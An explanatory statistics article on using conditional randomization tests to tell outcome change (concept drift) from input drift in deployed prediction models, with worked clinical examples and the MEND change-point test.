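# Conditional randomization tests for detecting when a deployed model's input-outcome relationship has changed

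## What changes when a deployed model goes stale?

A conditional randomization test checks whether two quantities are still related after accounting for a third. It can be used to maintain predictive models. A hospital, bank or software company trains a model on past cases and uses it on new ones, which may differ from the old ones after months or years. Sometimes the relationship between the facts of a case and its outcome has changed and the model needs refitting, and sometimes only the mix of cases has changed. These two changes can look much the same on a dashboard, but a conditional randomization test can distinguish them.

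### Two kinds of change

The deployed model is the predictor in use, whose fitness is in doubt. Each record of its use has three parts. The inputs, X, are the information available to the model, such as a patient's age and laboratory values or a borrower's income. The outcome, Y, is what happened later, such as an illness or a default. The time label, R, is the period the record comes from. *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup, with T periods, many records in each, and R running from 1 to T. The deployed model's prediction is a function of X, so it doesn't need to be recorded separately.

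Within any period, the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

p(X, Y | R) = p(X | R) × p(Y | X, R)

*Input drift*, also called covariate shift or data drift, is a change over time in p(X | R), the distribution of inputs among the cases that arrive. *Outcome change*, better known as concept drift or concept shift, is a change over time in p(Y | X, R), the distribution of outcomes for cases with given inputs.

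Some authors add a third kind, "target drift", which is a change in how common the outcome is overall. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) list it in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, which reports the consensus of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator. Target drift is useful to monitor, but the overall frequency of Y is the average of p(Y | X, R) over the cases that arrive, so if it changes, at least one of the two factors has changed.

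### A worked example

Suppose X is a yes-or-no input, where X = 1 means that a patient has some risk factor, and Y = 1 means that the patient falls ill. In each of two periods, 10% of patients without the risk factor and 50% of patients with it fall ill, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1 and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5. But the share of patients with X = 0 falls from 80% in the first period to 20% in the second.

The best possible classifier predicts "stays well" for X = 0 and is wrong 10% of the time. For X = 1 either guess is wrong half the time, so we can assume it predicts "stays well" there too. Its error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 in the first period and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 in the second. It more than doubled because the harder cases, those with X = 1, became more common, even though the relationship between X and Y did not change. Retraining would not help, since no classifier that sees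 only X can have an error rate below 42% on the new mix.

The relationship can also change while the mix stays at 80% and 20%. Suppose P(Y=1 | X=0) falls to 0.05 and P(Y=1 | X=1) rises to 0.7. The same classifier is then wrong in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18 of cases, just as before, but it is stale because it should now predict illness for everyone with X = 1. A retrained classifier that did so would have an error rate of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10.

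| | First period | Second period, input drift only | Second period, outcome change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with X = 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of illness when X = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of illness when X = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Error rate of the deployed classifier | 18% | 42% | 18% |
| Lowest error rate any classifier could reach | 18% | 42% | 10% |

One usual alarm monitors the inputs by comparing p(X | R) between periods. It goes off under input drift, when the deployed model is as good as any could be, but does not go off under outcome change, when the model needs replacing. Another usual alarm, on the overall error rate, behaves the same way.

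Both alarms work as intended. Under the input drift above, a clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would go from treating 20% of its patients to treating 80%, and it would want to know this even though every risk estimate is still correct. Rotalinti and colleagues make the same point about treatment thresholds in general. An error rate of 42% may also be intolerable whatever its cause. But an input alarm is evidence about p(X | R), and an error alarm is evidence about a mix of p(X | R) and p(Y | X, R). Whether the deployed model is out of date depends on p(Y | X, R), which neither alarm isolates.

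### Nine years of kidney injury predictions

Davis and colleagues documented a well-known case of model decay in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They used 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the United States to build seven regression and machine learning models that predicted hospital-acquired acute kidney injury. They then checked each model against admissions from the next nine years.

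*Discrimination*, how well a model ranks patients who develop the condition above those who do not, held up for all seven models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the c-statistic, the chance that a model ranks a random pair of such patients correctly, stayed at roughly 0.75 throughout. *Calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, got worse. Every model overpredicted risk, and the overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network. Huang and colleagues cite the study as a case of deteriorating performance, which is right for calibration but wrong for discrimination.

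The kidney injury models probably faced both input drift and outcome change. Van Calster and colleagues note that the patient population grew older over the period and that more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes, while the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The 2017 study tied the overprediction to the falling rate of injury, and the divergence between modelling methods to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome.

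Overprediction alone would not have shown whether the relationship between X and the outcome had changed, though, because input drift can also cause it. If a model is somewhat wrong for some values of X, drift can concentrate cases at those values and make the model miscalibrated overall. Only a model whose risk estimates are exactly right for every value of X stays calibrated under any input drift, as estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 would in the worked example. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that also covers models of death within 30 days of admission, reports calibration drift driven by the mix of cases and finds that some modelling methods were less susceptible to it than others.

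EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Because the score was fixed, its average prediction could rise only through input drift, in this case towards patients it rates as riskier. The fall in mortality among such patients is hard to explain without an outcome change as well, and better anaesthetic, surgical and postoperative care is a plausible cause. Better care may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients, in which case it caused both changes.

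### What monitoring teams measure

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources, excluding work on language models, and found that monitoring most often targets model performance, data drift and anomalous inputs. Common tools for detecting data drift are statistics that compare two samples, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and measures of distance between distributions. For concept drift, the review describes methods that track the error rate, which need true outcomes, and methods that compare the distributions of older and newer data, which do not.

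Nearly half of the sources in the review describe monitoring that uses no true outcomes. In the table's outcome-change column, the inputs and the deployed model's predictions have the same distributions as before, so no statistical test that uses only inputs and predictions can detect the change.

Teams work this way largely because outcomes arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud that surfaces only with a later chargeback and loans that default months after the lending decision. Engineers instead monitor input drift and data integrity, though these correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 94 studies, gathered similar complaints from practitioners that many shifts do no harm and some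 failures never show up as a shift. Engineers often set thresholds by individual judgment, such as alerting if the share of premium accounts moves by more than ten percent, and standard two-sample tests raise so many alerts that they cause alert fatigue.

Medicine has more at stake but, as far as the reviews can establish, not much more monitoring in place. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies that met their criteria, few of them on live monitoring. Hospitals differed widely in what they checked after introducing a model. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

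Rotalinti and colleagues, who advise regulators, list accuracy, sensitivity and similar performance metrics as ways to detect concept drift, but add in a footnote that these "do not uniquely identify concept drift". They advise looking first for a drop in performance, then for changes in the population or in measurement, and then for changes in how staff label outcomes. They offer this as a way to rank the likely causes, but they consider it an open problem how much of a decline to attribute to each kind of drift.

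### The null hypothesis

A test aimed at outcome change alone starts from a null hypothesis, the default claim against which it looks for evidence. Here the default is that the relationship has stayed put:

H₀: p(Y | X, R) = p(Y | X) for every period R = 1, …, T

H₀ states that Y is independent of R given X, meaning that once a case's inputs are known, knowing its period adds nothing about how it will turn out. The condition "given X" is essential. Under the input drift of the worked example, the outcome and the period are related, since 18% of patients fall ill in the first period and 42% in the second, but H₀ is still true because the change in X accounts for the whole difference. The alternative that Huang and colleagues consider is a change point, a period after which p(Y | X) differs from what it was before.

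H₀ does not involve the deployed model, so evidence against H₀ is evidence that the relationship has changed, but not that the model has got worse. For example, if the chance of illness at X = 0 fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, H₀ would be false, but the classifier's error rate would fall from 18% to 14%.

A test computes one number from the records, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability, if H₀ is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The test rejects H₀ when the p-value is no higher than a level fixed in advance, often 5%. Its *false alarm rate*, or type I error, is the probability of rejecting when there is no outcome change, and the test is *valid* if this rate does not exceed the stated level. Its *power* is the probability of rejecting when there is an outcome change. A valid test can still have little power. For example, a rule that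 ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time is valid at the 5% level, but its power is also 5%.

By this standard, comparing error rates is a poor test of H₀. With 500 cases from each period of the worked example, the error rates under input drift, 18% and 42%, differ by more than eight standard errors. H₀ is true in this case, so the comparison has a false alarm rate near 100%. Under outcome change H₀ is false, but the error rate is 18% in both periods, so the comparison rejects H₀ only about 5% of the time, no better than the random rule. Comparing the input distributions fails in the same two ways.

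With a single yes-or-no input, an analyst can compare outcomes between the two periods separately for patients with X = 0 and patients with X = 1. Under input drift, the chances of illness match within each group. Under outcome change they differ, 0.10 against 0.05 in one group and 0.50 against 0.70 in the other, and with 500 cases per period each gap is a little under three standard errors. But a hospital record may hold hundreds of inputs, and so few patients share all of them that there are no groups to compare. The analyst could instead fit a regression of Y on X and R, but if the regression has the wrong form, input drift can look like outcome change. The conditional randomization test removes that risk by redrawing the time labels from a model of how the inputs drift, so its false alarm rate does not depend on a correct model of the outcome.

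## How does the conditional randomization test work, and why may its outcome model be wrong?

The conditional randomization test (CRT) compares the records' real time labels with artificial ones. If the relationship between inputs and outcome has not changed, a record's outcome provides no more information about its period than its inputs already do. Artificial labels that fit the inputs as well as the real ones should therefore produce data that look like the real data. If outcomes are more strongly linked to the real labels than to the artificial ones, this is evidence that the relationship has changed.

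In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès, Fan and colleagues introduced the test to find which of many variables, such as genetic variants, matter for an outcome such as a disease. They test a variable by redrawing it from its distribution given all the others. Huang and colleagues adapted the test to monitoring by redrawing the time label.

In a randomized trial, the researchers set each patient's chance of receiving the treatment, so they can reassign treatments by computer and see how large a difference between the groups arises by luck. Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, describe the CRT as a variant of this older procedure, known as Fisher's exact test. In monitoring, the period takes the place of the treatment.

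### The algorithm

The analyst needs three things. The first is a set of n records, each with inputs Xᵢ, an outcome Yᵢ and a time label Rᵢ. The second is a test statistic S, which can be any number computed from the records, with large values suggesting an outcome change. The third is a *drift model*, p(R | X), which gives the probability that a case with inputs X comes from each period. The test then runs as follows:

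1. Compute S on the real records.
2. For each record, draw a new time label from p(R | Xᵢ), without using the outcome or the real label. Keep Xᵢ and Yᵢ as they are.
3. Compute S again, using the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K redrawn values of S.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of redrawn values at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1)

For example, if K = 999 and 30 of the redrawn values are at least as large as the real one, p = 31/1000 = 0.031. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 redraws. More redraws make the result depend less on chance.

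Candès and colleagues call their approach "model-X" because it assumes the distribution of the explanatory variables is known but assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on them. When the variable being tested is the time label R, the analyst needs to know only the distribution p(R | X).

The statistic usually contains an *outcome model*, any model of Y given X that the analyst fits inside the test. For example, the analyst can fit one outcome model to the records labelled "before" and another to those labelled "after", and let S be the average squared difference between their predictions. These models are separate from the deployed model, which the algorithm doesn't need. A team could use the deployed model's predictions to build S, but the test would be equally valid if those predictions were badly out of date.

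### Why the false alarm rate is controlled

Suppose that H₀ is true and the drift model is correct. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of a record's time label once we know both its inputs and its outcome:

p(R | X, Y) = p(R | X) × p(Y | X, R) / p(Y | X)

Under H₀, p(Y | X, R) equals p(Y | X). Their ratio is therefore 1, whatever form the two functions take, so p(R | X, Y) = p(R | X).

With all the inputs and outcomes held fixed, each label, real or artificial, is a random draw from p(R | Xᵢ). The real list of labels and the K redrawn lists are therefore K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. This makes them *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Someone given all K + 1 lists in random order, along with the inputs and outcomes, could do no better than guess which was real.

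The same is true of the K + 1 values of S, because the analyst computes each in the same way from one of the lists. If there are no ties, the real value is equally likely to have any rank. With K = 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, and p is as low as 0.05 only in that case. For any level α, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. Ties can only make false alarms rarer, because the formula counts a tied value against rejection. The bound of α holds for every possible set of inputs and outcomes, so it also holds on average over them.

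The outcome distribution p(Y | X) cancels out in this proof, and the proof does not require S to contain a good outcome model, or any outcome model. Huang and colleagues state the result as a limit for large samples, but their proof, which follows that of Candès and colleagues, works for any number of records.

The proof requires the analyst to choose S in advance, or at least without looking at the variable to be redrawn, as Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2019) specify in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*. Suppose an analyst computes ten unrelated statistics on the real labels, picks the most impressive one and runs the CRT with only that one. The false alarm rate at the 5% level could then be about 40%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Picking the best of ten is fine if the analyst repeats the selection for every redraw. Likewise, if S involves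 fitting outcome models to the records before and after some date, the analyst must refit them for every redraw. This takes a lot of computation with a large model and 999 redraws, and Candès and colleagues call the test's computational demands a major limitation.

A smaller complication is that the proof treats each record's period label as an independent draw, so the number of records per period is random, whereas Huang and colleagues fix these numbers in advance. The redrawn batches therefore vary in size while the real ones do not. This hardly affects a difference between two rates but could distort a statistic that is sensitive to batch size. Using only redraws with the same number of records in each period as the real data solves this problem. The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues does this by shuffling the real labels, giving higher probability to shuffles in which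 the labels are more likely given the inputs.

### The test on the worked example

In the worked example's input drift, the risks stay at 0.1 and 0.5 while the share of patients with X = 1 rises from 20% to 80%. We take 100 records from each period and define S as the share of patients who fall ill in the second period minus the share in the first. This crude statistic ignores X, so its expected value is 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24 even though H₀ is true.

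Of the 100 or so patients with X = 0, about 80 come from the first period and 20 from the second, so the drift model gives them a probability of 0.2 of belonging to the second. For patients with X = 1, the probability is 0.8. About 10 patients with X = 0 and 50 patients with X = 1 fall ill. After a redraw, the expected number of ill patients is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 among the 100 in the second period, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 in the first. The redrawn differences centre on 0.24, as the real difference does, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A real difference of 0.24 is then typical of the redrawn differences, and the test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

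The centre of the redrawn differences also moves with the sample. If unusually many patients with X = 1 happen to fall ill, the real difference will tend to be above 0.24, and so will the redrawn ones, because each redraw keeps the same patients and outcomes.

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the time labels at random, so every patient is equally likely to end up in either period. The shuffled differences centre on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.065, and the test rejects when the real difference is above about 0.11. The real difference has a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.063, so the test rejects about 98% of the time. Shuffling breaks the link between period and outcome, as it should, but it also breaks the link between period and inputs, so the test counts the whole effect of the input drift as evidence of an outcome change.

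With one yes-or-no input, the analyst can instead shuffle labels within each group of patients, which needs no drift model. Berrett and colleagues describe this as a well-known solution for categorical variables. When inputs are continuous or numerous, analysts often sort similar cases into bins and shuffle within each bin. Binning no longer guarantees the false alarm rate, because patients in the same bin still differ and the mix within a bin can drift. The ordinary permutation test is the extreme case, with every patient in one bin.

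### Why a wrong outcome model does no harm to validity

The difference in illness rates amounts to an outcome model in which X has no effect, which is badly wrong here. The test is still valid because the error affects the real and redrawn data in the same way, and this also holds for subtler errors. Suppose an analyst regresses Y on X and R, but the regression has the wrong form, and input drift gives R a spurious coefficient of about 0.3. In a textbook test, the analyst compares this coefficient with 0 and may well reject the null hypothesis. In a CRT that uses the coefficient as its statistic, the analyst refits the faulty regression to every redrawn data set. The redrawn labels have the same relationship to X as the real ones, so they also get spurious coefficients of about 0.3.

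Textbook p-values can be too small even when the regression has the right form. Candès and colleagues simulated 500 records with 200 inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, and fitted a logistic regression that was correct for the data. For an input with no effect, the p-value should be below 5% in 5% of simulations, but it was below 5% in 17% to 19%, depending on the setting. In one setting it was below 0.1% more than twenty times as often as it should have been. The error rates were almost the same with 5,000 records and 2,000 inputs, so more data did not help when the number of inputs grew in proportion. The textbook formula relies on having many more records than inputs, which a hospital with hundreds of variables per patient may not have. The CRT does not use the formula, so it can use the same regression without this problem.

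### What a wrong outcome model costs

A poor outcome model leaves the test valid but reduces its power. In the worked example's outcome change, the overall illness rate is 18% in both periods, so a CRT based on the difference in illness rates can't detect the change and rejects only about 5% of the time, however many records it has.

Katsevich and Ramdas worked out which statistic is best. They first show that any valid test that relies on a known p(R | X) must keep its level for each fixed set of inputs and outcomes, as the CRT does. With those fixed, H₀ leaves only one possible distribution for the labels. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful way to tell two fully specified distributions apart, then applies. The most powerful test against a particular outcome change is a CRT whose statistic is the likelihood of the outcomes under that change:

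S = p(Y₁ | X₁, R₁) × p(Y₂ | X₂, R₂) × … × p(Yₙ | Xₙ, Rₙ)

For the outcome change above, this statistic gives the CRT a power of roughly 55% with 100 records per period and 99% with 500. In practice, the analyst wouldn't know the new risks of 0.05 and 0.70 in advance and would need an outcome model to estimate them. A more accurate model brings the test's power closer to the best possible.

Katsevich and Ramdas also calculated the price of an inaccurate outcome model in a simpler case. In terms of two periods, with R equal to 0 or 1, suppose that

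Y = g(X) + βR + noise

where β is the amount by which every outcome shifts in the second period and the noise has variance σ². The analyst estimates the function g from separate data, with a mean squared error of E². In large samples, and for small shifts, the standardized test statistic is approximately normal with variance 1. Its mean is 0 if there is no outcome change, and otherwise

β√n × s / √(σ² + E²)

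where s² is the average variance of R given X.

Suppose this mean is 2.5 with a perfect outcome model, for which E² = 0. A one-sided test at the 5% level then has a power of about 80%. If the outcome model's errors are as large as the noise, so that E² = σ², the mean falls to 1.77 and the power to about 55%. Getting back to 80% would take twice as many records. The outcome model's errors act like additional noise, so for a fixed shift β, the power still approaches 100% as records accumulate, no matter how poor the estimate of g is.

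This result depends on the shift having the same direction and size for every case. In the worked example, the outcome change raises the risk for some patients and lowers it for others, and the crude statistic has no power to detect it at any sample size. The statistic therefore has to be sensitive to the kind of change that occurs, even though the outcome model doesn't have to predict outcomes especially well.

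Predictive accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide when choosing an outcome model. In *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests*, Shaer and Romano (2022) train the model both to predict well and to make the test statistic large when conditional independence fails. In their experiments on simulated and real data, this consistently increased the number of correct discoveries for penalized linear regressions and deep neural networks while keeping false alarms under control. They studied which variables matter for an outcome rather than changes over time, but the same reasoning applies when the variable is the time label.

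Whatever the outcome model, the test also needs *overlap*, meaning that cases with given inputs could have occurred in more than one period. In the formula, s² measures how uncertain a record's period is once we know its inputs. In the worked example, s² is 0.25 when the mix of patients stays the same, since each patient is equally likely to come from either period. Under the input drift it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which reduces the mean of the statistic by a fifth for the same shift β. If the inputs revealed the period completely, s² would be 0, every redraw would reproduce the real labels, and the test could never detect anything.

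### Why the test has to assume something

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test that assumes neither a drift model nor an outcome model cannot be useful when the inputs are continuous. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies H₀, its power is at most 5% against every alternative. This is true for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. By contrast, a permutation test of ordinary independence between two variables controls false alarms without assumptions like these and can still have power.

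The proof encodes the outcome in the inputs. Suppose a test rejects 60% of the time under some real outcome change. We can replace the digits of one continuous input, such as blood pressure, from the tenth decimal place onwards with a code for the outcome. The inputs now determine the outcome by the same rule in every period, so the period gives no further information about the outcome and H₀ is true. But the altered records are almost identical to the originals, so the test still rejects about 60% of the time. Its false alarm rate for the altered distribution is therefore about 60%, so the test is not valid.

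A test could examine the distant digits for a code. Shah and Peters therefore consider many possible codes and show that the test must fail to detect at least one of them. They also add a tiny amount of noise to keep the altered variables continuous.

A test that is valid for every distribution has to allow for implausible ones, such as one where the tenth decimal place of a blood pressure reading encodes the patient's outcome, and this leaves it unable to detect anything. The theorem doesn't apply to the worked example, where X has only two values and so has no distant digits that could encode the outcome. Most real inputs are also recorded with limited precision, but when hardly any two cases are alike, the analyst faces much the same problem.

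The theorem does not apply when the drift model, p(R | X), is known. If there is a real outcome change, the outcome carries some information about the period, so hiding the outcome in the distant digits of the blood pressure readings makes p(R | X) depend on those digits. In the original records, p(R | X) did not depend on them, so an analyst who knows the true p(R | X) can rule out the altered distribution. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when a distribution like p(R | X) is known.

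Shah and Peters's proof assumes that records are independent draws in which the period is random. Monitoring teams often compare batches of fixed size instead, and Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) extended the result to this case in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. They start with any valid test for n₁ records from one period and n₂ from another. They then imagine a much larger sample with random periods and apply the test to the first n₁ records from one period and the first n₂ from the other. If either period has too few records, they accept H₀. This procedure is a valid test for random periods, so by Shah and Peters's result its power is at most α. The chance of having too few records shrinks to zero as the imagined sample grows, so the original test's power is also at most α.

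These theorems show that some assumption is necessary, but they may not explain why tests fail in practice. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, argue that hidden dependence does not seem to account for the frequent failures of popular tests. They studied a widely used family of tests based on kernels, which are measures of similarity between cases, and found that a key cause of false alarms is error in estimating averages given the conditioning variables, which in monitoring are the inputs X. In practice, the analyst therefore has to work out which relationship they can estimate well enough.

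### Redrawing outcomes instead of time labels

A CRT can also redraw the outcomes and keep the time labels. Conditional independence is symmetric, so if H₀ is true and p(Y | X) is known, new outcomes drawn from p(Y | X) are exchangeable with the real ones by the same argument as before. The test then needs a correct outcome model instead of a drift model.

*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) presents DetectShift, a method for comparing two data sets, such as an older and a newer one. It has separate tests for changes in the inputs, the outcomes, both together, the inputs given the outcome, and the outcome given the inputs. The last is a conditional randomization test. Its statistic uses two classifiers that predict which data set a record came from, one using inputs and outcomes and the other using inputs alone. The statistic is the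 estimated difference between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes minus the estimated difference between the input distributions, which leaves the part due to a change in the outcome given the inputs. To get a p-value, the test replaces each outcome in the newer data with a draw from an estimated p(Y | X) and recomputes the statistic.

In the worked example, suppose the outcome model again ignores X and gives everyone the average risk across both periods, 0.30. Under the input drift, 42% of patients in the second period actually fall ill, but only about 30% would in the redrawn outcomes. The difference between the periods would therefore centre on 0.12 instead of 0.24. With 100 records per period, a test based on this difference would give a false alarm about three times in four. The same outcome model would not cause these false alarms if the analyst redrew the time labels instead.

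Maia Polo and colleagues are clear about this weakness. They prove that their tests for the other kinds of change are valid, provided in one case that the outcome is discrete, but for outcome change they prove only an upper bound:

false alarm rate ≤ α + average total variation distance between the estimated and true outcome distributions

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here it applies to all the outcomes in the newer test data jointly, so small errors add up. Suppose the true risk is 50% for every case and the outcome model puts it at 52%. The distance is 0.02 for one record but about 0.8 for 4,000 records, and the bound then allows almost any false alarm rate. The bound describes the worst case, and a particular statistic may be much less sensitive to the error.

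In simulations by Maia Polo and colleagues, the tests rejected close to 5% of the time when there was no change. But for outcome change, they drew the outcomes from a linear model with normally distributed noise and used an outcome model of the same form, so the experiment did not test the effect of a wrong outcome model. They also applied the method to monthly credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020, with about 4,000 test records a month and an outcome model based on decision trees. From February 2020, a growing part of the total change came from the outcomes and from their relationship with the inputs. They suggest that relief measures by banks during the pandemic could explain this. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true p(Y | X) for real data, so nobody knows how accurate the false alarm rate is either.

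Redrawing time labels has the corresponding weakness, since errors in p(R | X) can raise its false alarm rate. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that they "merely shift the burden of knowledge" from the outcome to the explanatory variables. They consider this reasonable when researchers control the explanatory variables, understand them much better than the outcome, or have plenty of records without outcomes. Monitoring teams rarely control which cases arrive in which period, so they have to estimate p(R | X), but they often do have many records without outcomes. When a loan takes months to default, for example, the lender knows its inputs and date long before its outcome. Estimating p(R | X) is an ordinary classification problem of predicting the period from the inputs, so the lender can use every loan record. Only the records with known outcomes can help to estimate p(Y | X).

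Redrawing outcomes could still be the better choice when a team understands the outcome well, for example because a stable physical process produces it, but the inputs drift in complicated ways. For hospital admissions or loan defaults, the relationship between inputs and outcome is usually what the team understands least, and the test is meant to check whether that relationship has changed.

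## How does the test find a change and date it?

The relationship between inputs and outcome can change at only one point when there are two periods, but at any of eleven when there are twelve months of records. A team that has to refit its deployed model wants to know when the change happened, because it should refit on the records from after it. Huang and colleagues designed a test called MEND, whose CRT statistic checks for a change at every possible date and picks the most likely one.

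### The statistic

For each candidate change point τ, from 1 to T − 1, the analyst fits one outcome model to the records from periods 1 to τ and another to the records from later periods. Both models, f₋ and f₊, then predict the outcome of every record, whichever side of τ it comes from. The analyst averages the squared difference between their predictions:

D(τ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (f₋(Xᵢ) − f₊(Xᵢ))²

The statistic S is the largest of D(1), …, D(T − 1), and the estimated change point is the τ that gives the largest value.

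Because both models predict for the same cases, a different mix of cases before and after τ does not by itself make D(τ) large. If the outcome models were exact for every X, D(τ) would be zero whenever there was no outcome change, however much the inputs drifted. Real outcome models are imperfect, so input drift can still raise D(τ) above zero, but it also raises the D(τ) computed from the redrawn data.

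Nie and Nicolae (2022) had already used almost the same statistic in *Detection and Localization of Changes in Conditional Distributions*, with outcome models that average the outcomes of cases with similar inputs. They assumed that the inputs have the same distribution throughout and got their p-values by permutation or bootstrap instead of a CRT, so input drift can cause false alarms.

### A case with four periods

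Suppose a hospital has four periods of 500 patients each, and 80% of patients have X = 0 throughout. The risks of illness are 0.10 for X = 0 and 0.50 for X = 1 in the first three periods, then 0.05 and 0.70 in the fourth. The outcome model is simply the share of patients with each value of X who fell ill. Leaving out sampling error, the three candidates give these values:

| Candidate change point | Risks before (X = 0, X = 1) | Risks after (X = 0, X = 1) | D(τ) |
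|---|---|---|---|
| After period 1 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.083, 0.567 | 0.0011 |
| After period 2 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.075, 0.600 | 0.0025 |
| After period 3 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.050, 0.700 | 0.0100 |

The last value is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010. At the earlier candidates, the "after" group mixes patients from before and after the real change, which dilutes the difference. Nie and Nicolae proved that their statistic follows this pattern in large samples. If a share ρ* of the records precedes the true change and a share ρ precedes the candidate, then D is ((1 − ρ*)/(1 − ρ))² times its peak value at an earlier candidate and (ρ*/ρ)² times its peak value at a later one. Both factors are below 1, so the maximum falls at the true date.

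Sampling error adds a little under 0.001 to each D(τ) on average, so S is typically about 0.011. Because the mix of patients is stable here, the drift model gives every patient an equal chance of belonging to each period. A redraw spreads the fourth-period patients across all four periods, leaving mostly sampling error. Only about 5% of redraws give a maximum above 0.0037, and the test detects the change in well over 90% of samples.

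Taking the largest of three values raises the chance of a false alarm unless the threshold also rises. If the analyst had chosen the third candidate in advance, the threshold for D(3) would have been about 0.0028. Comparing the maximum with that threshold would give a false alarm rate of about 10%. MEND needs no extra correction because the analyst also takes the maximum of the three values on every redrawn data set, which raises the threshold to 0.0037.

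A common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of candidates. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring candidates share most of their records, so their statistics tend to be high or low together. The redraws account for this overlap, but they require a lot of computation. With ten periods and 999 redraws, the analyst fits two models for each of nine candidates on 1,000 data sets, or 18,000 models in all.

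### What drives the power

The test's power depends heavily on the number of labelled records, meaning those with known outcomes. With 100 patients per period instead of 500, the sampling error in D(τ) is five times as large, the threshold rises to about 0.018, and the power falls to roughly 30%. Extra records without outcomes improve the drift model but do not reduce this error.

The position of a change also affects how easily the test detects it. When there is no change, the expected value of D(τ) is roughly proportional to 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of records before τ. With ten equal periods, it is nearly three times as large at the first and last candidates as in the middle. The threshold for S depends mostly on these noisy end candidates, and a change in the middle has to exceed the same threshold. Nie and Nicolae multiply D(τ) by a factor proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), which makes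 the noise equal at all dates, and exclude candidates too close to either end. With that scaling, a change just before the last of ten periods takes nearly three times as many records to detect as an equally large one in the middle. MEND neither scales D(τ) nor excludes end candidates, but an analyst could add both steps without affecting validity.

The analyst has the most freedom in choosing the outcome model. Katsevich and Ramdas proved that the likelihood of the outcomes is the most powerful statistic however the inputs are distributed, so the analyst only needs a good estimate of p(Y | X, R). This favours flexible learners when there is plenty of data. But with 100 labelled records in each of ten periods, the model for the data after the last candidate change time is fitted to only 100 records. If it overfits, its errors inflate D(τ) on both the real and redrawn data and hide the change.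 A simpler learner may then give the test more power. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the lasso, a linear regression that drops inputs with little predictive value.

How the analyst turns the fitted models into a statistic also matters. According to Katsevich and Ramdas, some researchers build the statistic from a model's coefficients and others from how well the model predicts the outcomes. Their theorem favours the second approach, though they did not compare the two in experiments. D(τ) compares two models with each other, not with the outcomes. In the four-period case, the drop from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rise from 0.50 to 0.70 are about equally strong evidence of a change, each more than three standard errors. But the drop adds only 0.002 to D(3), while the rise adds 0.008. A likelihood statistic would give them similar weight because it accounts for rates near zero varying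 less by chance. The analyst could compute the likelihood of the outcomes under each pair of before and after models and use the largest as the statistic.

### Changes that the statistic misses

Huang and colleagues' D(τ) compares predicted averages, so it misses changes that don't affect the averages. Suppose the outcome is a patient's length of stay, and its spread doubles while its average for given inputs stays the same. Both outcome models estimate the same averages, so D(τ) contains only estimation error. That error shrinks as records accumulate, but so does the threshold, so the test's power stays low. The deployed model's predictions would still be right on average, but any margins of error it reports would be too narrow.

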